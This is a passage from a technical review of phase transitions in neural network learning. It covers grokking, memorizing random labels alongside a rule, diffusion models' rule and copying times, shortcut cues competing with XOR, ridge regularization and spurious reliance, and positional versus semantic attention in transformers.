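where the angle brackets are averages over the 50 networks. It depends on the shape of the distribution of m and not on its overall scale. At a true transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at the same value of the control parameter. They crossed at a training share of about 0.39 in the first sweep and 0.418 in the second, where the crossings were also closer together.

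Another test used the variation in m between networks, whose peak should keep growing with p at a true transition but level off at a smooth change. A formula for unlimited growth fitted better than one that levelled off. The difference in the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing fits, was 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second, and a difference above 10 usually counts as strong evidence. But Bi and colleagues compared only one formula of each kind, and their largest prime is less than eight times their smallest. Growth that levels off at much larger p would look the same over this range.

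The boundary may also depend on how long the networks trained. Varma and colleagues' network learned addition modulo 113 from only 12% of the table, after about 18 million passes over its data. Bi and colleagues stopped at 40,000 updates, which with 40% of the table and their batch size is over 13,000 passes for p = 53 but only about 320 for p = 397. Gu and colleagues' theorem implies that any fixed share of the table is enough for large p if training finds the smallest weights that fit. The crossing near 0.4 may therefore be a property of Bi and colleagues' training procedure, and repeating the sweeps with more updates would show whether it moves.

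Other studies of grokking use different variables. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) also treats the modulus as the size but looks for the transition in training time. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) varies the hidden size and finds that a measure of how gradient changes spread through the network rises continuously during training, from 0.90 before grokking to 1.20 after. These results are hard to combine because each study enlarges or measures something different.

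Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition is first-order or continuous. In the finer sweep, U became negative for the two largest primes, which suggests a first-order transition. However, if each network had to be in one of two phases, the 50 values of m near the boundary should have formed two clusters, and they formed only one. The mixed phase might explain this. If every network near the boundary contains some neurons that have found the rule and some that have not, a measure of the whole network could still form a single cluster. Examining individual neurons, as Rubin and colleagues did, would test this explanation.

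## Learning rules and memorizing facts at the same time

Maps of grokking put memorization and generalization in separate regions, but many tasks require both. English speakers turn "jump" into "jumped" by a rule but have to remember that the past tense of "go" is "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses this example to motivate a solvable model in which a network must both learn a rule and memorize labels that the rule does not predict.

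### Rules and facts in one training set

Each input in the model is a list of d random numbers. A teacher perceptron labels a fraction 1 − ε of the n training examples as +1 or −1. The remaining fraction ε are labeled by coin flip. These examples are the "facts", and a network can reliably get them right only by memorizing them.

Farné and colleagues measure two errors. The generalization error, or rule error, is the share of new inputs on which the network disagrees with the teacher. The memorization error, or fact error, is the share of facts in the training set that the network gets wrong. A network that always applied the teacher's rule would have a rule error of zero and a fact error of 50%, because the facts have random labels that match the rule half the time. A lookup table that guesses on new inputs would have a fact error of zero and a rule error of 50%.

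With ε = 0, this is an ordinary teacher-student model. With ε = 1, there is no rule to learn, and the model becomes the storage problem that the physicist Elizabeth Gardner studied in the 1980s, which is to find how many random labels a network can fit. A perceptron with continuous weights can fit up to two random labels per weight, a limit known as the Gardner capacity.

Between these extremes, Farné and colleagues used the replica method to calculate both errors for very large d and n. One result is the largest number of examples per dimension, α, at which a perceptron can still store every fact. For a perceptron trained with the hinge loss, which penalizes outputs that are wrong or only narrowly right, this limit satisfies

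1 = α × [½ − ((1 − ε)/π) × arctan(α(1 − ε)/π)].

The limit is 2 when every label is random, 2.2 when half are, and 3.8 when a tenth are. It rises as the fraction of random labels, ε, falls because the same weights can fit all the examples that follow the rule.

The training data do not mark which labels are facts. Half the random labels agree with the rule, so the data look exactly as if the teacher had labelled everything and someone had then flipped a fraction ε/2 of the labels at random. The learner therefore cannot distinguish facts from label noise. Only the evaluator knows which labels were random, and counts it as a failure if the network does not reproduce them.

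### How a kernel can hold both

A perceptron handles this task badly at any regularization strength, because it has to use the same few weights to express the rule and store the facts. Farné and colleagues compare it with wider networks with a hidden layer of fixed random features, so training changes only the output weights. Width matters because, with a squared-error loss, such a network can generally fit at most one arbitrary label exactly per output weight.

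As the width grows without limit, such a network becomes kernel regression. Its output is a weighted sum over the training examples, each multiplied by its similarity to the new input. The similarity is K(ρ), where ρ is 1 for two identical inputs and close to 0 for two unrelated ones. For random inputs, only two properties of K affect the errors:

L = K′(0) and M = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0).

In the kernel K(ρ) = Lρ + Mρ², ρ is the cosine similarity between two inputs, L is the strength of the linear part, and M is the strength of the nonlinear part. With 10,000 dimensions, two unrelated inputs typically have a ρ of about 0.01, so ρ² is only 0.0001. When an input is compared with itself, ρ and ρ² are both 1. The nonlinear part can therefore correct the output on a stored example while hardly changing the output on unrelated inputs. The linear part carries over to new inputs, so the model has to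 learn the rule through the linear part.

### The price of regularization

Without regularization, every nonlinear kernel fits all the facts, however many examples there are. But facts that contradict the rule distort the linear part. Regularization reduces this distortion by letting the network fit the training labels less closely, which can improve the learned rule but make the network forget some facts.

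For the squared-error loss, the regularization strength that minimizes the rule error is

λ = L × [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1] − M,

or zero if this is negative. M appears in the formula because the nonlinear part has the same effect on the rule as regularization. It absorbs labels that the linear part cannot explain. The rule is learned best when λ + M reaches a certain total, and only λ harms recall. A kernel whose M alone equals that total needs no regularization, so it can store every fact and still learn the rule as well as any kernel trained with this loss.

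The ratio M/L that achieves this depends on the share of facts but not on the amount of data. It is 0.57 when there are almost no facts, 0.94 when ε is 0.1, and 5.3 when ε is 0.5. The table shows the errors the formulas give for ε = 0.1 and 2.2 examples per dimension. The erf and ReLU kernels come from two common types of neuron.

| Model | M/L | Rule error, no regularization | Fact error, no regularization | Rule error, best λ for the rule | Fact error, best λ for the rule |
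|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 22.9% | 19.6% | 20.8% | 24.4% |
| erf kernel | 0.09 | 22.1% | 0% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| ReLU kernel | 0.36 | 21.2% | 0% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| Matched kernel | 0.94 | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

When each of the four models is tuned for the rule, their rule errors are nearly the same and close to 20.1%, the lowest any method could achieve here. Their fact errors, however, range from zero to almost 25%. Kernels with M/L above 0.94 also store every fact, but they learn the rule less well because their nonlinear part regularizes it too strongly.

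With the hinge loss, no kernel is best at both tasks. The ReLU kernel's rule error falls to 20.3% after tuning, but the regularization that lowers the rule error raises the fact error.

More data reduces the conflict. With the squared-error loss and many examples, the rule error is approximately

[√(1 − a²) / (πa)] / √α, where a = (1 − ε) × √(2/π).

At 100 examples per dimension, the rule error is about 2.4% without facts, 3.8% when a fifth of the labels are random and 7.3% when half are. The leading term of this error is the same for every kernel and regularization strength, so with enough examples, settings that store all the facts have almost the same rule error as other settings of the same method. But the best possible rule error falls in proportion to 1/α, much faster than 1/√α. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can learn the rule that quickly and also store the facts.

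The same conflict arises with other kinds of rule. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* analyses kernel regression on a task that requires learning a relational rule and remembering one exception to it.

### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

Farné and colleagues tested these ideas on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were photographs of cars, each labeled +1 or −1 at random. In the first experiment, they trained on about 12,300 images, a fifth of them cars, and measured the rule error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs. They used a fixed kernel with a setting, called the bandwidth, that controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.

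The trade-off appeared again, but the best bandwidth for the rule now depended on the regularization. It was about 4 when the researchers tuned the regularization and about 6.75 when they used almost none. In the theory for this loss, the same bandwidth is optimal in both cases. Two kernels with the same L and M also performed differently on the photographs, although they had performed alike on random inputs. L and M are therefore not enough to predict where the boundaries lie on real images.

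In a second experiment, the networks learned their own features. The experiment used 6,144 images, including 1,228 of cars, and compared two-layer and four-layer convolutional networks, each with about 2.74 million trainable weights. The researchers trained each network without regularization, froze its features, and then refitted only the output weights at each of 257 positive regularization strengths.

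With random features, the two-layer network got many of the facts wrong at the setting that was best for the rule. Learning the features improved both scores at that setting but did not remove the trade-off. With the features that the four-layer network learned, the setting with the lowest error on new cats and dogs still gave no errors on the cars, averaged over five training runs.

The four-layer network had only 432 features feeding into its output, too few to store all 1,228 facts if the features were random. The network must therefore have stored much of the information in the features themselves during training. This means the refitting tests whether regularizing the output makes stored facts inaccessible, not whether regularization during training prevents storage. The researchers also regularized whole networks during training and saw a similar pattern, but some of those runs had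 not settled when training ended.

The task is also easier than the theoretical one because all the facts are cars, so a network that recognizes cars can treat them separately from the cats and dogs. In the theoretical model, facts look the same as any other input. Giving random labels to some of the cats and dogs would be a closer test.

### Two clocks in generative models

In a generative model, memorization means copying training examples. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) studied when diffusion models begin to do this. These models are trained to recover original examples from noisy versions, and they generate data by starting from random noise and removing it in steps.

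The data were strings of 36 bits, each equal to +1 or −1, divided into groups of G bits. A string is valid if every group contains an even number of −1s. With G = 3, the third bit in each group is the product of the first two, so the rule is a version of XOR. There are about 16.8 million valid strings for G = 3, and a typical training set had 4,096 of them. A model that had learned the rule and generated every valid string with equal probability would produce a training string about once in 4,096 attempts.

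For each run, Wang and colleagues recorded a rule time, the first step at which over 90% of generated strings are valid, and a memorization time, the first step at which over 10% are copies of training strings. They call the interval between the two the innovation window, when most of the model's output is both valid and new.

The memorization time hardly depended on the rule. For a six-layer diffusion model, it was approximately

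35 × N^1.14 steps,

where N is the number of training strings. Doubling the training set delays copying by a factor of about 2.2. The rule time depended strongly on the group size but little on N, at least for small groups. The table gives approximate times for N = 4,096.

| Group size | Steps to learn the rule | Steps until copying begins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 460,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 460,000 |
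| 4 | 100,000 | 460,000 |
| 6 | 100,000 in two of three runs | 460,000 |
| 9 or more | not learned within a million | 460,000 |

Both times came sooner in larger networks, so extra capacity did not necessarily widen the window. The number of bits a rule involves does not by itself determine how slowly it is learned. A rule that exactly K of the 36 bits must be +1 took about as long to learn as parity with groups of two. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the mathematical form of the rules, since a count only requires adding bits while parity requires multiplying G of them together.

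Models may fail to learn hard rules because they start memorizing first. This would explain why models did not learn the rule for G = 6 from 1,024 or 2,048 strings but could learn it from 4,096 or more, when memorization began later. But only one of three runs learned it from 65,536 strings. Memorization cannot explain those two failures, because the formula predicts that it would start after more than ten million steps, and training stopped at one million. Whether a model learns a rule near this limit also depends on chance.

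The researchers gave a model partly noisy strings and observed which string it moved them towards. Early in training, valid and invalid strings attracted nearby inputs about equally. Once the model had learned the rule, valid strings, including those outside the training set, attracted inputs from a wider area. Much later, training strings began to attract inputs that were closer to other valid strings. The first change was sudden and affected nearly all the generated strings together, while the copying of training strings spread gradually.

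Transformers that generate the bits one at a time also learned the rule before they began copying, but the gap between the two was shorter. With 4,096 training strings, the fitted formula predicts that copying starts at about 6,700 steps, roughly 70 times sooner than in the diffusion model. For G = 6, a weight decay of 0.3 gave the widest gap, whereas moderate weight decay made little difference in the diffusion models.

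### The reverse of grokking

Unlike networks that grok, these generative models learned the rule first and memorized later. One reason is that the two kinds of training have different optimal solutions. A network that has learned modular addition gets every training example right, so it can keep a low loss without storing any of them. A diffusion model reaches its lowest possible training loss by reproducing only the training strings, so a model that generates all valid strings equally often can still lower its loss by favouring those it trained on.

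Stopping training early can therefore hide later copying in a generative model, whereas on a map of grokking it hides later generalization.

### Labels for a diagram with both abilities

The four categories on Liu and colleagues' map can badly misdescribe a network when a task includes facts. Suppose that 30% of the labels are coin flips, and a network has learned the rule and memorized every coin flip in the training set. Its training accuracy is 100%, but its held-out accuracy is only 85%, because nobody can predict new coin flips. With thresholds of 90%, this network would be classified as memorizing. A network that had learned the rule perfectly but none of the facts would score 85% on both and fall in the confusion region.

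A diagram for such a task needs separate scores for the rule and for memory, which give four regions: neither, rule only, memory only, and both. For a classifier, the rule score should be measured on new inputs labelled by the rule alone, and the memory score on training examples with random labels. For a generator, the rule score should count only valid strings that are not in the training data, because copies of training strings are valid too. At G = 9 and above, these copies account for the valid output beyond what chance would produce.

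The memory score also needs a baseline. With G = 2 and 65,536 training strings, a quarter of all valid strings are in the training set, so a model that learned only the rule would exceed a 10% threshold for copying. Wang and colleagues raised the threshold in such cases.

Even these two scores do not always show how a model follows the rule. With G = 3, there are only four valid groups, and a model can make millions of new valid strings by combining them. Wang and colleagues found that for groups of up to 12 bits, most valid groups that models generated had appeared in the training data. A model may therefore have memorized valid groups without learning to compute parity. Leaving some valid groups out of the training data entirely would help distinguish memorizing groups from computing parity.

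Detecting a shortcut requires another score, from a test where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. A network that tells cats from dogs by their backgrounds could do well on new photographs from the same collection and also remember every car, so it would fall in the phase diagram's region for both abilities. Stronger regularization might make it forget the cars but keep a simple shortcut.

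## A simple shortcut competing with a harder rule

When the intended rule is the XOR of two input bits and a third bit is a cue for the label, a network can learn either the rule or the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if exceptions to the cue are rare enough, the network learns the cue first. It still relies on the cue after as many training steps as it would have needed to learn XOR without the cue.

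### Majority and minority groups

Each input has d bits, and both the bits and the labels are +1 or −1. The third bit is the cue. It equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples, which form the majority group. The remaining fraction λ are exceptions and form the minority group. (In this section, λ does not mean the strength of weight decay.)

With λ = 0.1, a network that copies the third bit gets 100% of the majority group right and 0% of the minority group, for an overall held-out accuracy of 90%. A network that has learned XOR scores 100% on both groups. Accuracy on the minority group therefore distinguishes the two networks.

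LaBonte and Muthukumar trained the network on a fresh batch of examples at every step, so it could not lower its loss by memorizing them. This leaves only the competition between the cue and XOR.

### Why the network learns the cue first

The network has one hidden layer of neurons that pass on positive inputs and block negative ones. It multiplies each neuron's result by an output weight, a, and averages over the neurons.

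Two neurons are enough to copy the third bit. One has a positive output weight and fires when the bit is +1, and the other has a negative output weight and fires when the bit is −1. XOR takes four neurons, which together compute

½ × (|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|).

This is +1 when the first two bits differ and −1 when they match.

The cue is also easier to learn. While the network's weights are small, training pushes each neuron's weight on the third bit by about a × (½ − λ), whatever the neuron's other weights are. The first two bits are informative only together, so the push towards XOR depends on how far a neuron already points in the XOR direction. A random neuron with 100 inputs barely points that way.

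LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three stages. The first is sign alignment. A neuron helps to copy the cue only if its weight on the third bit has the same sign as its output weight, and about half the neurons start with the wrong sign. The push has the right sign, and the weight on the third bit starts out much smaller than the output weight, so it soon flips. This takes a number of steps proportional to

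√(log d / d) / η,

where η is the learning rate.

In the second stage, the weights grow exponentially. A larger weight on the cue makes the output weight grow, which speeds up the growth of the weight on the cue. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the weight on the cue grows by about (½ − λ) × η = 2% per step and doubles every 35 steps. The XOR feature also grows exponentially, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this stage, the network's answer equals the third bit on nearly every input.

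In the third stage, which takes up most of training, the cue suppresses the XOR feature.

### How large margins starve the harder feature

An example's margin is the network's output multiplied by the label. It is positive when the network is right and large when the network is confidently right. With the logistic loss used here, each example influences training in proportion to

1 / (1 + e^margin).

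An example's influence is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.1 at a margin of 2.2, and 0.007 at a margin of 5.

A network that copies the cue with growing confidence gives majority examples a margin of about +m and minority examples a margin of about −m. The majority examples could teach the network XOR as well as any others, but their influence shrinks as m grows. The minority examples keep an influence close to 1, but there are few of them. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that suppression of the XOR feature strengthens exponentially with m.

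*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the same mechanism with two classes of points in a plane. When horizontal position alone could not separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden neurons used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly made horizontal position enough to separate the classes, and the network then ignored vertical position.

### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem describes networks in the limit of many input bits. It requires small starting weights, a small learning rate, large batches and a hidden layer whose width grows with d, but no faster than some power of d. The most restrictive condition is that λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so the share of exceptions must shrink to zero as the number of bits grows.

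Under these conditions, with probability approaching 1, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group after a number of steps proportional to log d / η. Somewhat larger starting weights reduce the number of steps slightly. Margalit Glasgow had proved that a similar network learns XOR in about that many steps when there is no cue.

A fixed λ of 0.1 does not satisfy the condition, because 1/log d falls below 0.1 once d exceeds about 22,000. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated a network with λ = 0.1 and 100 input bits, and it went through all three stages. The run illustrates the theorem, although the theorem does not cover it. Their analysis of the first two stages does hold for any fixed λ below ½.

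The third stage needs the condition because exceptions limit how confident the network can become. The weight on the cue grows at a rate proportional to

(1 − λ) − 1 / (1 + e^−m).

This is positive only while m is below ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for λ = 0.1. Above that value, the minority examples outweigh the majority examples and push the weight on the cue back down. In the proof, m keeps rising to about log log d, where e^−m equals 1/log d. If λ were larger than 1/log d, the growth would reverse before the end of the stage.

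The network relies on the cue even though a batch can contain many exceptions, because the majority examples outweigh them. For example, if λ is 1/(log d)², which satisfies the condition, the required batch size puts more than d × (log d)⁴ exceptions in every batch.

The theorem describes the network after a particular number of steps. It does not rule out that the network learns XOR later.

### When the share of exceptions stays fixed

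For constant λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer what they call preliminary evidence. In simulations with a large enough λ, the weights on the cue grew exponentially and then shrank, and several neurons learned the XOR feature after about 500 steps. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly, but it retained the cue. Its neurons split into two sets, one for XOR and one for the cue, and the XOR set was larger when λ was larger.

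They also solved a simplified version of the equations for a single neuron. In this version, m settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ). Each majority example then has an influence of λ and each minority example an influence of 1 − λ, so the total influence available for learning XOR is

(1 − λ) × λ + λ × (1 − λ) = 2λ(1 − λ).

Without a cue it would start at ½, so the cue reduces it to a fraction 4λ(1 − λ). The XOR feature still grows exponentially, only more slowly. If it starts at size w₀, it overtakes the cue after

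ln(√m / w₀) / [2λ(1 − λ) × m × η] steps,

counted from the moment m settles. The table gives values for η = 0.05 and w₀ = 0.001.

| Share of exceptions (λ) | Held-out accuracy from copying the cue | Margin at which m settles | Influence left for XOR, compared with no cue | Steps until XOR overtakes the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 2.2 | 36% | 370 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 4.6 | 4% | 1,700 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.4% | 11,400 |

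The step counts show only a trend, because the formula leaves out interactions between neurons. No one has proved that a whole network always makes this switch.

### Varying the difficulty of the cue

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already derived the factor 4λ(1 − λ) by assuming that one part of a network has learned the cue as well as possible and the rest has learned nothing. They also ran experiments in which both the rule and the cue were parities, which depend on whether the number of −1s in a set of bits is even or odd. Adding bits to either set makes that parity harder to learn. The networks had 100 hidden neurons and trained on fresh data.

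The researchers measured how long a network took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the rule (97.5% accuracy) on data where the cue and the rule were unrelated. Simpler cues generally caused longer delays, but even a cue almost as complex as the rule caused some delay. Their theory explains this by the initial push towards a parity, which shrinks by a factor of about √n for each bit added to the parity, where n is the number of input bits. For inputs of 20 bits, the push towards a 4-bit parity is several thousand times stronger than the push towards a 10-bit one, ignoring constants. The network learns an easy cue early, so the rule has to develop under weak gradients for longer.

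The cue's reliability had little effect on learning time until the cue agreed with the rule on about 80% of examples. Above that, learning time rose steeply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the cue initially influences training more than the rule does only above some level of agreement, and that neurons trained on a very reliable cue are hard to retrain. But a steep rise does not require a phase transition, because a smooth curve can also look like a threshold on a plot. For example, if learning time is inversely proportional to 4λ(1 − λ), where λ is the fraction of examples on which the cue and the rule agree, the rule takes 1.6 times as long to learn at 80% agreement as at 50%, 2.8 times as long at 90% and 25 times as long at 99%.

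With 99% agreement, the networks eventually learned the rule perfectly, which supports LaBonte and Muthukumar's evidence for constant λ. They also kept the cue in a separate group of neurons when agreement was high, but partly forgot it when agreement was about 60%.

These results depend on an unlimited supply of examples. With fixed training sets of 20,000 or 40,000 examples, many networks never learned the rule well, and the outcome depended heavily on their random starting weights. Limited data can therefore turn a delay in learning the rule into a permanent failure to learn it.

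Networks sometimes learn the cue and the rule at the same time. Qiu and colleagues found this with a 7-bit staircase cue and a 14-bit staircase rule. In a staircase function, each term adds one bit to the previous term, so learning the early terms helps with the later ones. A phase diagram for such a task would have no clear point at which the network switches from the cue to the rule.

### A condition for an early lead

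Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition under which the cue dominates early in training:

strength of the cue × (1 − 2λ) > strength of the intended feature.

With λ = 0.1, the cue must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended feature, and with λ = 0.4, it must be more than five times as strong. If the condition holds, majority examples have positive margins on average and minority examples have negative ones during an initial period. The proof assumes lazy training, in which the neural tangent kernel stays fixed, and does not establish how long this period lasts.

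Fazla and Hashemi tracked a similar pattern in a large image network trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which land birds usually appear against land and water birds against water. The network's response to the background grew much faster than its response to the bird. However, they don't define the two strengths in their formula, so anyone using it to find the boundary for new photographs would first have to decide how to measure those strengths.

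### Shortcuts without large margins

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that keeping margins small during training is not enough to prevent shortcut learning in linear networks, so large margins are not its only cause. They assume that the data form clusters and that most examples belong to clusters that share the cue. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) then has larger eigenvalues for the cue, so the network learns it faster.

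The cue also keeps more influence after training has finished. Suppose that the centres of the clusters are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin. With a squared-error loss, the weight that the finished network gives to the direction of a cluster has size

π / (σ² + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. With σ² = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. With σ² = 0.001, the weights are almost equal, at 0.998 and 0.98. The imbalance therefore comes from the spread within clusters as well as from their sizes.

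Gradient starvation explains why LaBonte and Muthukumar's network learns XOR slowly, but a network can favour a cue for other reasons too. Lim and colleagues show that the preference for the cue can persist when training penalizes large outputs.

### Regularization and reliance on a cue

In the formula for clusters, the variance σ² has the same effect as a penalty on large weights. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies how such a penalty affects reliance on a cue. The paper divides each input into core features x, which determine the label apart from noise, and cue features s, which are correlated with x but do not themselves affect the label. In a photograph of a boat, x is the boat and s is the blue background.

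To measure reliance, they keep the background and replace the boat with an object chosen independently, x′, such as a truck. The measure is

C = covariance of f(x′, s) and y,

where f is the model's output and y is the label of the original photograph. The new object carries no information about the old label, so any covariance must come from the background. A model that ignores the background has C = 0.

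C also limits how well a model can do when objects and backgrounds are unrelated. If outputs and targets both have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error on such data is at least

2 − 2√(1 − C²).

For C = 0.5, this is 0.27.

Bombari and Mondelli analyse ridge regression, where the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Without a penalty, and with enough data to determine the weights, the expected value of C is zero. The data are then enough to establish that only the core features matter, and label noise does not bias the weights towards the cue.

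A penalty changes this. Suppose one core feature and one cue feature each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The true weight is 1 for the core feature and 0 for the cue. With unlimited data, ridge regression gives the following results.

| Penalty | Weight on the core feature | Weight on the cue | Reliance C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
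| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The penalty favours splitting the weight between two correlated features, because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. With a very strong penalty, C falls again because all the outputs shrink. That fall can mislead, because the weight on the cue still rises relative to the weight on the core feature, from 76% of it at a penalty of 1 to 88% at a penalty of 10. For a classifier that uses only the sign of the output, the relative weights matter more than C.

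The covariance of the data also affects reliance on the cue. Bombari and Mondelli's upper bound on C is higher when the core features almost determine the cue, because the data then contain little evidence for telling the two apart. It is also higher when most of the cue's variation lies along a few directions, which is how they define a simple cue, such as a uniform blue background. As they spread the variation in the backgrounds of 10,000 photographs of boats and trucks more evenly over many directions, reliance on the background fell.

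### Networks with many more weights than examples

The finding that C is zero without a penalty does not carry over to large networks. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer networks on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, and the networks relied substantially on the cue even with almost no regularization.

Their explanation uses a network with fixed random features. They prove that when such a network has many more features than training examples, its predictions closely match those of ridge regression with a larger penalty. Part of this effective penalty remains when the explicit penalty is zero. It grows as the nonlinear part of the neurons' response gets stronger relative to the linear part, and it shrinks as the number of examples per input dimension rises. Farné and colleagues found a similar effect in their kernels, where the nonlinear part acted as regularization on the rule.

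In one experiment, a common type of neuron (tanh) produced an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the network relied on the cue even without explicit regularization. With a more nearly linear neuron, the penalty was about 0.005 and the network hardly relied on the cue. The theorem covers only fixed features, so it explains the trained networks only by analogy.

### What validation loss selects

Designers often choose the regularization strength by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss, which is the loss on held-out data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that in ridge regression this procedure selects a model that relies on the cue.

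The proof assumes that the core features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that there are enough examples for the number of inputs and the amount of label noise. As the penalty rises from zero, the loss on new data from the same source first falls, because the penalty reduces the effect of label noise. Reliance on the cue rises over the same range and keeps rising past the penalty that minimizes this loss, so C is positive and still increasing at that penalty.

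A model at this minimum can rely on the background with little harm to its validation performance, because the background does help predict the object in data from the same source. If boats appear on water as often in the validation photographs as in the training photographs, the validation results give the designer no reason to prefer a weaker penalty. More validation data of the same kind would only locate the same penalty more precisely.

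Setting the penalty slightly below the value that minimizes validation loss would be worthwhile in this model. The loss is flat at its minimum, so a small reduction in the penalty barely raises it, while reliance on the cue falls in proportion to the reduction. To see that benefit, a designer would need validation data in which the cue and the core features are unrelated, or separate scores for the majority and minority groups. The result does not mean that weaker regularization always reduces reliance, because in a large network an effective penalty may remain after the designer has removed the explicit one.

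### A diagram of correlation and training time

The XOR results support a rough phase diagram whose axes are the share of exceptions and training time. The order parameter is accuracy on the minority group.

| Share of exceptions | Training time | What the network does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed λ below ½ | End of exponential growth | Follows the cue | Proved for large d |
| Much smaller than 1/log d | About log d / η steps | Follows the cue | Proved for large d |
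| Much smaller than 1/log d | Much longer | Perhaps switches to XOR very late | Unknown |
| Fixed and large enough | Longer than the growth stage | Learns XOR and keeps the cue | Simulated, and calculated for one idealized neuron |
| Zero | Any | Could follow either, since both fit every example | Training data cannot decide |

The border between following the cue and learning XOR should move to later times as exceptions become rarer. In the idealized formula, the time grows roughly as 1/λ, up to logarithmic factors. Nobody has proved where this border lies for a network of a given size. Held-out accuracy changes little at the border when exceptions are rare. With λ = 0.01, crossing it raises held-out accuracy only from 99% to 100%, but minority-group accuracy from 0% to 100%.

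The border depends on time because XOR always gives the right label, so any network that has learned only the cue could still lower its loss by learning XOR. If the intended feature is unreliable, even unlimited training can end with the shortcut. Hongmin Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, calculated the border for this second case, using a linear classifier with two input bits, one intended and one a cue, whose errors are independent. With any ridge penalty, the fully trained classifier follows the cue if the cue is right more often than the intended bit in the training data. If the intended bit is always right, the classifier gives the cue some weight but never enough to change an answer.

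In one of Li's examples, the intended bit is right 77.5% of the time and the cue 90%, so the classifier follows the cue. It does worse than chance on new data where the cue is right 35% of the time, but better than the intended bit would where the cue is right 85% of the time. A point in the shortcut region therefore shows which rule the classifier follows, but the harm depends on the data people use it on.

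The diagram for XOR also has no memorization region, because every batch contains new data. With a fixed training set, a network could reach 100% training accuracy by copying the cue on most inputs and memorizing the exceptions. Training on the exceptions would then no longer move it towards XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof does not cover repeated data, deeper networks or several cues at once, so the border between copying with memorization and learning XOR has yet to be calculated.

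## Transformers given two rules that both fit the training data

In the XOR experiments, the cue was wrong on some training examples, so a network could lower its loss by learning XOR. On other tasks, two rules fit the training data about equally well. Three groups of researchers built such tasks for transformers and knew both rules in advance, so they could check which one each network had learned. One group varied the amount of data, another varied the mix, and the third varied the size of the starting weights.

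### Attending by position or by meaning

An attention layer replaces each word of a sentence with a weighted average of all the words. The weights can depend on the words' positions or on their meanings. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much data a simple attention layer needs before weighting by meaning becomes better than weighting by position.

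In their teacher-student model, a sentence has two words, each a list of d random numbers. The teacher's attention weights are

(1 − ω) × (weights based on meaning) + ω × (weights based on position).

The positional weights are fixed, and each word gives 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other word. For the weights based on meaning, the teacher scores both words along a hidden direction Q*, and each word gives more weight to words whose scores have the same sign as its own and are large in magnitude.

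Suppose the first word has a score of 1. Its semantic weight on itself is 0.88 if the second word's score is −1, and 0.5 if the second word's score is 1. With ω = 0.3, the teacher's combined weights are 0.80 and 0.53. A student that uses only position has to apply the same weight to both sentences, so it can match the teacher's average weight but not the separate weights for each sentence.

The student has one trainable direction, Q. Its input combines each word with a position marker, a fixed vector that is added to the first word and subtracted from the second. The order parameters are two overlaps, θ and m, which measure how closely Q matches the teacher's direction Q* and the position marker, respectively.

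Cui and colleagues found two minima of the training loss, which are settings of Q that no small change can improve. At the positional minimum, m is above zero and θ is zero, and at the semantic minimum the reverse is true. They compared the training loss at the two minima, including a penalty on large weights. Which minimum has the lower loss depends on ω and on the number of training sentences per dimension, α = n/d. The positional minimum has the lower loss below a threshold α_c, and the semantic one does above it, so the best solution jumps from one to the other, as at a first-order transition. The threshold generally rises with ω, because a larger ω makes the semantic part of the teacher weaker and so harder to detect.

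The calculation holds for very large d and relies on an unproved convergence assumption, although the replica method gives the same equations. The researchers tested the calculation by training students with d = 1,000 from two starting points, the position marker and the teacher's own direction, and comparing the final losses. The results agreed well with the calculated threshold. In further experiments, the switch required more data when the two sides of the attention calculation had separate trainable matrices or when the words were correlated.

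Held-out error drops noticeably at this transition, when the student switches to using meaning. Below the threshold, the attention layer even did worse than a linear model that can use only position.

For another task, Cui and colleagues trained a small transformer to replace each letter in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, so that A, D, D, C becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. They first blocked either positional or semantic information by fixing some weights at zero, then released those weights and continued training. The network kept the mechanism it had already learned. Both mechanisms count correctly, with test accuracy close to 100%, so held-out accuracy hardly distinguishes them and neither is a shortcut on this task.

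### The best minimum and the one that training finds

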